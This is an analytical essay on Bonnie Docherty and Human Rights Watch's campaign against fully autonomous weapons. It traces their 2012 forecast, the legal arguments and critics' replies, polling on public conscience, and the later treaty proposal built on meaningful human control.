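# Bonnie Docherty and Human Rights Watch on killer robots: the 2012 forecast and the changing treaty demand

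## The 2012 report: definitions, forecast and demand

Bonnie Docherty is a lawyer who specialises in disarmament and the laws of war. She works at Human Rights Watch and at Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. On 19 November 2012 the two institutions published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report on "killer robots", weapons that would pick and attack targets with no person deciding. Harvard Law School named Docherty as the report's lead author. *Losing Humanity* relayed a forecast that such weapons could be 20 to 30 years away and asked states to ban them by treaty before any army had one.

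Before she turned to killer robots, Docherty worked on weapons that had already harmed people. She had worked in humanitarian disarmament, the branch of arms control that starts from harm to civilians, since 2001, according to the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Bonnie Docherty, JD*. She investigated the use of cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, in Afghanistan, Iraq, Lebanon and Georgia, and then took part in negotiating the 2008 convention that bans them. She later advised the campaign for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Human Rights Watch's page *Bonnie Docherty* now lists her as the organization's senior arms advisor. The exact wording of the forecast and legal argument against killer robots matters because there were no blast sites to visit or survivors to interview, so the case had to rest on them.

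On the day the report was released, Charli Carpenter of the University of Massachusetts noted on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that some scholars had wanted a ban since at least 2004. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of scientists and philosophers, had proposed a norm against the weapons in 2010, and the group Article 36 had suggested an outright ban in April 2012. Carpenter still considered the report a watershed. Her own research had found that the involvement of Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross was the biggest factor in which weapons campaigns became prominent. She also credited the report with separating autonomous weapons from drones, which earlier critics had tended to conflate.

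### What counts as fully autonomous

That separation depends on how much a human being has to do with each attack. Human Rights Watch and the clinic sorted robotic weapons into three groups:

- Human-in-the-loop weapons can select targets and use force only on a person's command.
- Human-on-the-loop weapons can do both by themselves, while an operator watches and can override them.
- Human-out-of-the-loop weapons can do both with no human input or interaction.

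An ordinary remote-controlled drone is therefore a robotic weapon but not an autonomous one. Docherty and her colleagues used "fully autonomous weapon" to cover both out-of-the-loop weapons and on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is so limited that they are effectively out of the loop. They had in mind an operator who can override the machine but has no time to do so, and a single person overseeing a whole swarm. Under a narrower definition, a government could sit a soldier in front of a screen, allow half a second to override each attack, and call the weapon supervised. Even Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who supported such weapons, had written that oversight would fail if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

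The wider term is somewhat vague. It does not specify how few seconds an operator can have to intervene, or how many robots one operator can oversee, before supervision stops counting. The same machine can meet the definition or not, depending on how its crew uses it. Defences that fire automatically at incoming rockets and shells were difficult to classify from the start, because their speed leaves people little chance to intervene. Human Rights Watch classed these as precursors and maintained that fully autonomous weapons did "not yet exist".

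The 2012 definition is the one to use for judging whether the weapons forecast in 2012 have arrived, because other definitions give different answers. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a UK parliamentary committee, Watts quoted a later British definition, now withdrawn, that reserved "fully autonomous" for machines able to understand higher-level intent. Hardly any weapon would meet that test. Human Rights Watch now uses the broader term "autonomous weapons systems". Its *Killer Robots* defines these as systems that select targets and apply force based on sensor processing rather than human input, and accepts that some have existed for years.

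### The forecast and where it came from

In one sentence of the report's summary, Human Rights Watch and the clinic wrote that "some military and robotics experts" had predicted that fully autonomous weapons "could be developed within 20 to 30 years", which means 2032 to 2042 when counted from 2012. The unnamed experts made this prediction, and Docherty did not assign it a probability. The prediction is also only about development, and a weapon that engineers could build in 2035 might enter service much later, or never.

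Human Rights Watch (2012) made the forecast bolder in its press release, changing "some" experts to "many experts" and adding that some thought it would happen "even sooner". The addition has a basis in the report's first chapter, where Docherty and her colleagues drew on three military documents. All the dates they took from those documents fall before 2032, but none of the documents is quite a forecast of killer robots.

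The US Air Force wrote in *Technology Horizons*, its 2010 study of research priorities, that by 2030 humans would be "the weakest component" in a wide array of systems and processes. It was discussing the volume of data and the speed of decisions that new technology demands, and it proposed coupling people more closely to machines or augmenting them, possibly with drugs or implants. The passage is not about the decision to fire. The study came with a statement that it was neither a prediction nor a forecast, but the Air Force's chief scientist, Werner Dahm, did make predictions in public. Mayer (2010), in *Chief Scientist describes future technology*, quoted him telling a symposium that humans were still more capable than machines but that by 2030 this was "absolutely not going to be the case".

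Engineers in the Air Force study thought highly autonomous systems could already be developed, but they could not certify them because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the situations such a system might meet. The Air Force worried that adversaries might field the systems without certifying them. On that view, when such weapons appear depends partly on how much untested behaviour an army will tolerate.

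Docherty and her colleagues cited a British estimate that artificial intelligence was 5 to 15 years away. It came from the UK Ministry of Defence's *JDN 2/11* (2011), a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, so the estimated dates are 2016 to 2026. The ministry's staff described this as the apparent consensus, "with some outliers far later", but Docherty and her colleagues left out that qualification. In a later chapter of the note, the staff were more cautious, writing that the development of artificial intelligence was uncertain and unlikely before the next two five-year periods, which seems to mean before 2021.

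The report's other British date, autonomous swarms by 2025, comes from a chart in the same note. The chart plots ten levels of autonomy against time, from remotely guided aircraft at the bottom to "fully autonomous swarms" at the top. The US Air Force Research Laboratory devised the scale, and the UK Ministry of Defence warned in a footnote that the scale's definition of autonomy differed from the one used in the rest of the note. Readers can infer little from a high place on the scale about who authorises an attack. In a review of *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, Shields explained that such notes get less rigorous staffing than formal doctrine so that they can come out in time. The ministry has since withdrawn and replaced the note, according to its page on the *UK approach to unmanned aircraft systems*.

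The nearest date, 2020, was for "full-autonomy packages" on ground robots. Docherty and her colleagues took it from the *Unmanned Ground Systems Roadmap* (2011) by the RS JPO, a US military office that develops and buys such robots. The office stated an "ultimate goal of full autonomy", with supervised autonomy as the goal for the time being, but most of what it wrote about autonomy concerned driving tasks such as following a route, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic rules. Its list of needs included recognising combatants and non-combatants, but it reported that robots needed better algorithms to distinguish humans from other objects before they could work in crowded cities. Engineers had already mounted machine guns on prototypes. The office wrote that the safety and political consequences of lethal robots were not yet resolved.

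These sources mix two achievements, firing without human approval and judging whether an attack is lawful, and the UK Ministry of Defence came closest to separating them. Its staff imagined an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports back to a person, who authorises the strike. They wrote that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step". Some autonomous operation was probably achievable in 2011 in uncluttered settings with easily distinguished targets. Judging whether an attack in a crowded town was lawful would require artificial intelligence, and the 5-to-15-year estimate applied to that.

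Under the 2012 definition, a weapon is fully autonomous if it selects and engages targets without a human, however badly it chooses. Docherty and her colleagues cautioned that human-level intelligence might be much further off than the other dates, or impossible. This caveat protects their forecast less than it appears to, since a machine can meet the definition without anything like human intelligence. It supports their legal argument more, because it implies that armies might get the weapon long before anyone can give it judgement.

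### Why the weapons could not comply with the law

International humanitarian law, or the laws of war, governs how armed forces may fight during a war. The 2012 report's argument rests mostly on three of its rules. Distinction requires attackers to tell soldiers from civilians and to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Military necessity limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires the treaty's parties to check whether a new weapon would break the rules before they adopt it.

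Human Rights Watch and the clinic concluded that fully autonomous weapons could not obey these rules, because applying them takes human judgement. In many wars fighters wear no uniform, so a soldier at a checkpoint has to work out what an approaching person intends. Docherty and her colleagues imagined a frightened mother running after her children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person would probably recognise the fear and the game, but a robot might register someone charging at it and two armed figures. Proportionality seemed harder still, because it means weighing unlike things in circumstances that no programmer can list in advance. Docherty and her colleagues doubted the remedies that roboticists had proposed. Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology had designed an "ethical governor", software that would first check a proposed attack against a set of prohibitions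 and then run an algorithm to weigh civilian damage against military value. They thought this reduced a qualitative judgement to numbers. Others hoped for a solution from "strong AI", which would try to mimic human thought. Docherty and her colleagues replied that even a machine with humanlike cognition would lack emotion, compassion and the ability to understand people. They also objected on grounds of accountability and the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that appeals to public conscience.

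The weak point is the word "could", because Human Rights Watch and the clinic were claiming that no future system would be able to assess the legal principles properly. That is much stronger than the claim that robots in 2012 were unable to tell a frightened civilian from an attacker, which was hardly in dispute. The UK Ministry of Defence had also called distinction and proportionality particularly difficult problems for a machine, but its staff concluded that letting a system fire would be "entirely legal" if it could be shown to assess the principles properly. They also presented an argument for machines, which cannot hate and would not commit a massacre out of anger.

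A reader of Carpenter's post on Duck of Minerva attacked this argument, asking how well soldiers understand intentions and how anyone knew that a robot never would. He also pointed out that the law requires armies to avoid excessive civilian deaths, not to minimise them, so a restricted and supervised robot might comply. He still wanted the weapons banned, on the grounds that people have a right not to be killed on a machine's decision, but he thought that a campaign based on the limits of AI would get stuck in arguments about AI. Carpenter, a political scientist, replied that campaigners lead with the argument most likely to move their audience, and that Human Rights Watch's mandate tied it to humanitarian law. This explains the choice of argument but does not answer the objection. An argument based on what machines cannot do weakens as they improve, unlike one based on what they should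 not be allowed to do.

### The demand

Human Rights Watch and the clinic's main recommendation to all states was a legally binding international instrument to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. They also urged states to adopt national laws and policies to the same effect, and to review technologies and components that could lead to such weapons, starting at the very beginning of development. These reviews would start earlier than ordinary weapons reviews, since they would cover technology that nobody had yet put into a weapon. Separately, they asked roboticists to write a professional code of conduct for research on autonomous weapons.

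In comments to Harvard Law School, Docherty explained the urgency by calling the technology "alluring" and saying that the more countries invested in it, the harder it would be to persuade them to give it up. By this reasoning, a ban on use alone would come too late, so the proposed ban also covered development.

A ban on development, however, has to define what may not be developed. This is hard because much of the software that steers a robot around a ditch also steers it towards a target. Docherty and her colleagues called for an absolute prohibition, but in the fuller version of their recommendations they conceded that where to draw the line on autonomy needed further study.

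States took the question to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN-backed treaty whose protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records that in November 2013, a year after the report, the treaty's 117 states parties agreed to hold a meeting of experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in May 2014. The CCW works by consensus, so any of these states, including those developing the technology, could block a ban.

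## The case for an absolute ban, 2013–2018

### The first responses

On 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* came out, the US government issued the first national policy on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09, required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three kinds of weapon could go through the ordinary approval process: those that attack only targets a person has selected; supervised weapons that defend a base or vehicle against a sudden or massed attack and do not select people as targets; and unsupervised weapons that use only non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. Two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve anything else, including a robot that chooses people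 and kills them, before formal development and again before fielding.

*Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, called the directive "in effect a moratorium", though one with loopholes. It would lapse after ten years at most, and it did not bind the CIA. Nobody had defined an "appropriate" level of judgement, so it was unclear whether one operator managing a dozen weapons could meet that standard. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, thought the directive looked at first glance like "a stony rejection" of a ban. The wording supports Gubrud's reading. Human Rights Watch described the senior approval as a waiver of a prohibition, but the policy section does not forbid lethal autonomous weapons and only requires more senior officials to approve them. In January 2023 the department replaced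 the directive with one that follows it closely.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of nongovernmental organisations, launched in London on 23 April 2013 with Human Rights Watch as its first coordinator. It demanded a comprehensive ban by treaty, as Docherty and her colleagues had. A year later it had 51 member organisations from 24 countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014). In that paper, Human Rights Watch and the clinic answered a dozen objections to a ban. They answered critics again in a 2016 follow-up, *Making the Case*.

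Many of the objections came from Michael Schmitt, a law professor who had replied to *Losing Humanity* in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). Schmitt argued that Docherty and her colleagues had blurred the difference between a weapon that is unlawful in itself and the unlawful use of a lawful one. A rifle, for example, remains legal even if a soldier murders civilians with it. He wrote that "not every battlespace contains civilians", so a robot that cannot recognise civilians might still be lawful where there are none.

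Schmitt made a second argument with Jeffrey Thurnher, the army lawyer, in *Out of the Loop* (2013): people would still make the judgements the law requires, only earlier, when they programmed and launched the weapon. Human Rights Watch and the clinic replied that deciding to deploy a weapon is different from deciding to attack. At launch, a commander has to rely on a programmer's prediction of how the machine will behave in conditions that may have changed by the time it fires. This reply is stronger the more conditions can change between launch and firing, so it is strong against a robot that patrols a city for a week and much weaker against one that hunts warships for twenty minutes over an empty stretch of sea.

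### Who answers for an unlawful killing

The legal critics also thought that existing law could deal with responsibility. Docherty addressed that claim in Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), which she wrote and edited with help from students at the clinic. Suppose an army sends a fully autonomous robot into a town to attack enemy fighters, and it shoots a group of people any reasonable soldier would have recognised as civilians. Nobody wanted this or had seen the robot do anything like it before.

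A robot that killed someone could not be guilty of a crime, because a crime requires a guilty mind as well as a forbidden act, and a machine has no intentions. International tribunals also generally try only "natural persons", meaning human beings. Even if states changed that rule, Docherty argued, punishing a robot would be pointless because it cannot suffer or learn from a sentence.

The operator would be directly responsible only if he launched the robot to commit a crime, such as killing civilians. In this case, he meant to attack fighters, and the robot picked its own target. Even if someone did have a criminal purpose, prosecutors might struggle to prove who, since the operator and the programmers could blame each other.

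A commander can be guilty without ordering a crime. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are liable if they knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime, had effective control over the subordinate, and failed to prevent or punish the crime. Docherty thought the doctrine broke down at every step:

- The robot cannot commit a crime, so strictly there is no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for.
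- The commander needs to have had information alarming enough to call for an inquiry, and before the first killing there was none. Afterwards it is unclear how far the warning reaches. It might cover that one robot or every robot with the same software, and mistaken identity alone or errors of proportionality too.
- The commander cannot punish a robot, and may be unable to stop one that fires faster than people can react.
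- If the communications link fails, the commander may have no effective control at all.

Docherty argued that leaving the robot at base when no crime was foreseeable would defeat the purpose of having it. She also compared the robot with a human soldier to show the accountability gap. A soldier who murders civilians before his commander has any warning can stand trial himself, but a robot could kill repeatedly before any human had a duty to stop it.

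Docherty applied the same analysis to the programmer. A programmer who deliberately built a robot to commit war crimes would be criminally liable, but the one in this case did not intend the killing, probably did not foresee it, and knew less about the town than the commander did.

That leaves a civil suit for damages, where carelessness can be enough to establish liability. Docherty examined American law because she reasoned that victims who could not win in a country so friendly to plaintiffs were unlikely to do better elsewhere. The US government has waived its immunity from many suits, but not from those over policy choices, wartime combat or events in foreign countries. A robot's attack on a foreign town could fall under all three exceptions. The manufacturer is immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the company did not hide a known danger.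 It is also immune for harm done in combat. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, US courts barred suits against both the government and the maker of the ship's air-defence weapon.

Even without immunity, the victims' families would still have to prove that the robot was defective. One way is to show a manufacturing defect, meaning that the product did not work as designed. A court can infer such a defect when a car's brakes fail, but not when a robot kills a civilian, because the laws of war permit some incidental civilian deaths and the robot might have been working properly. Courts also seem not to have applied the manufacturing defect doctrine to software. The other way is to show a design defect, either because the product falls short of what consumers expect or because its risks outweigh its benefits. American judges have found even airbags and cruise control too complicated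 for the consumer test. Under the risk test, courts usually compare the product with a safer alternative, and at first there would be few similar weapons to compare.

Docherty considered one way round these obstacles, a no-fault scheme like those that compensate people injured by vaccines. Families would have to prove only that the robot had harmed them. She doubted that many governments would agree to it or that the weapons were valuable enough to society to justify it. Her main objection was that compensation without a finding of fault does not provide accountability, because it assigns no blame, deters little, and does not recognise that the victim was wronged.

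Schmitt and Thurnher had argued that an operator who sends a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians into an area full of them commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack. In *Advancing the Debate*, Human Rights Watch and the clinic agreed that commanders would answer for deliberately using a robot clearly unsuited to its surroundings. The dispute is therefore about unforeseeable killings, and on these the accountability argument is in tension with the argument of 2012. If robots are known to be unable to tell civilians from fighters, a commander who sends one into a town can hardly call the deaths unforeseeable. The accountability gap is widest for a robot so reliable that its error surprises everyone, but Docherty and her colleagues doubted anyone could build such a robot.

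The argument about civil liability has a different weakness. American immunity already leaves the victims of ordinary weapons without a remedy. The Vincennes had a human crew, and the relatives still could not sue. The same gap would exist with robots. Docherty also accepted that it would be fairly easy to hold the state that used the robot responsible. But there would be no individual who chose the target and could go to prison for it.

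### Why limits on use were not enough

Several critics preferred restrictions to a ban. They argued that a treaty could permit autonomous weapons on empty battlefields and in rare emergencies, and forbid all other uses. The security analyst Paul Scharre gave the example of an emergency in which millions of lives depended on attacking mobile launchers carrying nuclear missiles.

In *Mind the Gap*, Human Rights Watch and the clinic answered with the history of cluster munitions, which Docherty had investigated in the field. Even generally responsible armies had used those weapons widely in populated areas, although defenders had argued that they could lawfully be dropped on a lone military target in an unpopulated desert. Docherty expected the same to happen with robots, because a government that has them will be tempted to use them in forbidden ways when a war goes badly. Repressive governments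 and armed groups might also acquire the weapons and ignore the restrictions or reprogram the machines. Limits on use are also harder to police than a ban, under which any use is a violation. If the rule concerns populated areas, for example, someone has to decide each time whether the area was populated.

The cluster munitions precedent is good evidence that rules restricting a weapon to deserts fail in practice. The point about armed groups and repressive states is weaker, since anyone who would ignore a restriction would also ignore a ban. Docherty would have to reply that a ban on development and production leaves these groups and states no weapons to acquire. That is true only if the states able to build the weapons join the treaty, or if stigma restrains those that stay out, as she hoped it would.

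Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, thought that a ban would probably fail in practice. They also thought it was premature, because research on machine decision-making was only a couple of decades old and better automation might reduce mistaken attacks or allow armies to use less force. They wanted governments to develop shared norms gradually, without waiting for a treaty. Human Rights Watch and the clinic replied that informal norms would not restrain governments under the pressure of war, and that the weapons would be in service by the time such norms had formed. They defended the feasibility of a ban by pointing out that people had also called bans on landmines and cluster munitions impossible, and that states had banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies began to deploy them.

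Docherty and her colleagues answered the charge that a ban was premature with the precautionary principle from environmental law, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when the threatened harm is serious or irreversible. They pointed out that nobody had proved whether engineers could make the weapons lawful. This does not fully answer Anderson and Waxman's objection, because they saw risks on both sides. If autonomous weapons would have spared civilians, a ban would also lead to more civilian deaths. *Advancing the Debate* predicts that the dangers would outweigh the possible benefits, and argues that letting machines decide who dies is wrong even if they do it better than people.

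### The Martens Clause

Docherty developed the second answer into a legal argument in *Heed the Call* (2018), published by Human Rights Watch and the clinic. The argument rests on the Martens Clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it in 1899 to break a deadlock over the rights of occupying armies. In its modern form, the clause provides that where no treaty covers a case, people are still protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

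Docherty and her colleagues drew two duties from the principles of humanity. The first is to treat people humanely, which requires the compassion to want to limit harm and the judgement to know how. They argued, as in 2012, that a robot would have neither. The second is to respect human life and dignity. On dignity, they relied on Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, who separated the question of whether machines can target properly from whether they should hold the power of life and death. On this view, a machine treats the person it kills as an object, however accurate it is, because it cannot understand what a life is worth. The argument also covers enemy soldiers, so it rules out an exception for battlefields with troops but no civilians.

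The dignity argument therefore avoids the main weakness of the 2012 report, and its critics attack it on other grounds. *Algorithmic Aversion* (2023) reports that some experts find the concept of dignity too vague, while others point out that human soldiers often fall short of the standard and that victims may not care what kills them. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) doubted that he and his opponents would ever agree about the weapons' potential.

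Legal scholars also disagree about whether the Martens Clause can outlaw a weapon by itself. Schmitt and Thurnher regarded it as a failsafe for gaps in the law, and thought a weapon was very unlikely to violate the clause without also violating some other rule. Docherty and her colleagues replied that there is such a gap, because distinction and proportionality apply to autonomous weapons only in general terms. Some scholars read the clause as a mere reminder that customary law still applies, while others read it as an independent source of law that makes an offending weapon illegal. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position, that courts should use humanity and conscience to interpret doubtful rules. In 2015 the United States told other governments that the clause "is not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon", although it accepted that the clause was relevant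 to discussing the ethics.

Docherty and her colleagues became more cautious about the legal force of the Martens Clause. In 2014 they wrote that its plain language made humanity and conscience independent legal standards. In 2018 they set out the competing readings and claimed that, "at a minimum", the clause gives states factors to consider. The ban on blinding lasers, their best precedent, fits the cautious version. Campaigners and Red Cross lawyers invoked the clause and persuaded governments that blinding was abhorrent, but governments still needed to negotiate a protocol to outlaw the lasers.

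### Measuring the public conscience

To show what the public conscience dictates, Human Rights Watch and the clinic collected opinion polls, statements by experts and the positions of governments. The polls they cited all found more people against the weapons than for them:

| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, 2013 | 1,000 Americans | 55% opposed the trend towards using them |
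| Open Roboethics Initiative, 2015 | over 1,000 people, 54 countries | 56% opposed development and use |
| Ipsos, 2017 | 11,500 people, 25 countries | 56% opposed use |
| Belgian national survey, 2018 | about 1,000 Belgians | 60% wanted Belgium to support a ban, 23% did not |

These majorities are not large. In 2014 Docherty and her colleagues reported 68 per cent opposition in Charli Carpenter's survey, but that figure excludes respondents who were unsure.

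Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, published an experiment in 2016 that tested how firm public opposition to autonomous weapons was. He asked one group of Americans a version of Carpenter's question with no background. He told others that the weapons would protect US troops, or that they were or were not more effective than the alternatives. In the first group, 48 per cent were opposed, 38 per cent in favour and 15 per cent unsure. Support rose when the weapons seemed more useful, and Horowitz concluded that it was "too early" to say that public opposition put the weapons in breach of the Martens Clause.

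Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). She argued that Horowitz had given people reasons to like the weapons but no reasons to fear them, such as civilian deaths or malfunctions. She also thought he had measured when people will set their conscience aside rather than what they believe is right. In her own survey, she had asked people to explain their answers. Supporters mostly wanted to protect their own forces, while opponents tended to give moral reasons.

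Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had left out a scenario in which the weapons performed worse because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them, and he wanted to test how far that opposition went. He acknowledged that his respondents were a convenience sample, not a representative one. Carpenter is right that Horowitz's design could mostly show opinion moving in one direction. But campaigners were using the polls to argue for a permanent legal ban, so it matters if a sentence about protecting troops can change the result.

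A later experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Aversion*, moved opinion much further. In June 2022 it asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-mandated force attacking a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village, and to choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. With no information about errors, only 7 per cent chose the autonomous drone. Telling respondents that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents doubled the odds of choosing the autonomous one. Telling them that the remote-controlled drone was slightly more likely to make that mistake raised the odds about tenfold again. A larger difference in risk had no clear further effect, so some of the aversion comes from something other than the risk of such mistakes.

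The same researchers told one group that military officers would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians. This did not significantly change support, although in a separate survey 57 per cent of respondents thought it harder to assign legal responsibility for deaths caused by an autonomous drone. The accountability gap seems to matter more to lawyers than to the public. In *Morally opposed*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) found widespread moral conviction in two American surveys, but also that some attitudes depend on outcomes, above all on whether the weapons protect civilians. On this evidence, many people object to killer robots because they expect the machines to kill the wrong people, and that objection could fade if the machines became more accurate.

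Docherty and her colleagues conceded in 2018 that polls alone are a poor measure of conscience, since the wording affects the answers and respondents may not be thinking morally. They put more weight on experts who had thought about the subject at length. More than 3,500 scientists had signed a 2015 open letter calling for a ban, and over 160 religious leaders and more than 20 Nobel peace laureates had made similar appeals. In 2017 the founders and chief executives of 116 robotics and AI companies urged governments to act. These letters show that many informed people felt strongly, but not what share of experts agreed, because they gave those who disagreed no way to say so.

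The remaining evidence for a ban was the positions governments had taken. By July 2018, 26 states supported a preemptive ban and more than 100 had called for some legally binding instrument. Almost every state that spoke at the CCW meeting in April 2018 wanted to keep human control over the use of force. Docherty and her colleagues treated that as near-agreement on a ban, reasoning that a requirement of human control is "effectively equivalent" to a ban on weapons without it. That follows only if states mean the same thing by control, and they acknowledged in the report that nobody had yet defined the term. The Pentagon, for example, had required "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012 but could still approve lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch and the clinic nevertheless asked the CCW's members to agree in November 2018 to negotiate a ban, and to finish by the end of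 2019.

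## From a ban to prohibitions plus duties of human control, 2016–2026

### Control enters the argument

Human Rights Watch used the phrase "meaningful human control" for years before it changed its treaty demand. At the first CCW meeting on killer robots, Human Rights Watch (2014) hoped governments would start to agree that people should always have such control over the decision to kill in each attack. In the same statement, it thanked the handful of states that had echoed its call for a preemptive ban.

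Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic wrote the memorandum *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) for delegates to the CCW's April 2016 meeting. It defines meaningful human control as control over which targets a weapon selects and attacks, in every attack and not just over the operation as a whole. The memorandum cites precedents to show that the law could require such control. A 1907 convention let navies lay unanchored contact mines only if the mines became harmless within an hour after those who laid them lost control of them. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids mines that the victim sets off but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control. Environmental law requires states to control pollution, and Human Rights Watch and the clinic thought a similar duty could apply to weapons.

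That would have been a positive obligation, a duty to do something. In 2016, however, they recommended only a ban on development, production and use, with matching national laws. The subtitle of Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case*, published that December, still included the phrase "need for a preemptive ban".

The 2016 memorandum changed the definition of a fully autonomous weapon from one that selects and engages targets without human intervention to one that does so "without meaningful human control". The reach of the ban now depended on what counted as control. The memorandum also shortened the forecast, citing the 2015 open letter from AI researchers to argue that the weapons could be ready "within years, not decades".

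In April 2018 Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, the campaign's coordinator, addressed the CCW twice. In her *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (Wareham, 2018), she described the campaign as working to keep human control "by banning" fully autonomous weapons. Four days later she told delegates that the way forward was to agree how much human control is acceptable and to prohibit weapons that fall short of that level.

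That August, in her *Statement by Human Rights Watch to the Convention on Conventional Weapons*, Docherty backed negotiations on a treaty to require meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets. She said such a requirement is "effectively the same as a prohibition on weapons that lack such ...". She repeated the remark in print in *Banning 'Killer Robots'* (Docherty 2018).

The 2016 definition makes this close to a tautology. But it is not true of a weapon that soldiers can control in some places and not in others, because a duty of control forbids only the uncontrolled use and lets companies keep building and selling the weapon. The 2012 demand covered development and production as well as use. Docherty ended the 2018 speech by asking for a treaty that would both maintain human control and prohibit fully autonomous weapons.

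### The treaty proposed in 2019 and 2020

Docherty and her students then prepared an outline of a treaty, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published as *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), with Docherty as lead writer, gives the fullest account of the outline and legal precedents for each part.

The treaty would apply to every weapon that selects and engages targets on the basis of sensor processing rather than human input. That includes Israel's Iron Dome and the US Phalanx, which automatically shoot down incoming rockets and missiles. Docherty (2020) explained in the question-and-answer paper *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* that this wide scope was meant to stop any troubling weapon from escaping scrutiny. She did not expect the final treaty to restrict Iron Dome or Phalanx,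 because they work within tight limits, fire at munitions and let a person override them.

Within that scope, states would take on three kinds of obligation:

- **A general obligation** to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. It governs conduct, not a particular technology, so that it covers weapons nobody has yet imagined, and policing as well as war.
- **Prohibitions** on developing, producing and using two classes of weapon. One is weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, for example because they are too complex for their users to understand. The other is weapons that select people as targets from data such as weight, heat or sound.
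- **Positive obligations** for all other weapons in the scope, which armed forces and police could use only with meaningful human control.

In November 2019 the campaign wrote that a treaty "could" prohibit weapons that target people. By February 2020 Docherty was presenting this ban as part of the proposal, regardless of whether a human had meaningful control. She argued that killing people on the basis of such data violates their dignity. The campaign credited the idea to a 2019 paper by Richard Moyes of the group Article 36.

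Docherty and her colleagues divided human control into decision-making, technological and operational components. The decision-making components concern the operator, who should understand the surroundings, know what the weapon might take for a target, and have enough time to deliberate. The technological components concern the weapon, which should behave predictably and consistently, pass relevant information to the operator, and let a person intervene after activation. The operational components limit where and for how long the weapon operates, what kinds of target it can attack, and how much time can pass between a human's legal assessment and the strike.

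No single component of meaningful human control is enough, and Docherty and her colleagues left negotiators to decide which to make compulsory. Docherty answered the complaint that the standard was too abstract by saying that the law often relies on such standards. For instance, a commander is responsible only for troops under his "effective command and control", and courts and commentators have worked out over time what that means. Her reply is fair, but courts clarify a rule by judging cases, so armies would be using the weapons while the meaning of "meaningful" was still unsettled. That uncertainty affects which weapons would be banned. Docherty's own example of a banned weapon was a system that applies force based on machine learning and so has unpredictable effects. Depending on the reading, that covers nearly any drone that recognises tanks with a trained neural network, or only those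 that surprise their operators.

### Two weapons under the old and new demands

A small unmanned aircraft could circle over an area, search for enemy radar, and dive on any transmitter whose signal matches one in its library. A soldier would launch it, but nobody would approve the target. The 2012 demand would have barred states from developing, producing or using such a weapon, because it selects and engages targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch might have called such a simple machine a precursor, as it did automatic rocket defences, but its definition contains no exception for precursors.

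Under the later proposal, the treaty would cover the aircraft, but the two prohibitions probably would not apply to it. It homes in on transmitters, although it may also kill the radar's crew, and its operators can know in advance which signals will attract it. An army could therefore keep it but would have to control how it is used. A commander could probably send it for half an hour over an air-defence site he had just studied, if he could call off the attack, but probably not for two days over a city where the enemy might park a radar beside a hospital. A version that added signals to its own library without human authorisation would probably be illegal to build.

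Both demands would ban an unsupervised quadcopter that searches a trench for body heat and attacks whatever matches. They differ if an operator watches every attack, understands the software and has a full minute to cancel. In 2012 Human Rights Watch was not asking states to ban that version, which would have been a human-on-the-loop weapon with real supervision. The later treaty would ban it anyway, because the machine still picks out people by their heat. The demand therefore became stricter for the quadcopter, even though it became looser for the radar weapon.

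### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed a similar structure in May 2021. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* reported that the ICRC wanted states to prohibit unpredictable systems and systems that target human beings, and to regulate the rest. The ICRC (2021) stressed that the user of an autonomous weapon "does not choose, or even know" its specific target, or the precise time and place of the strike.

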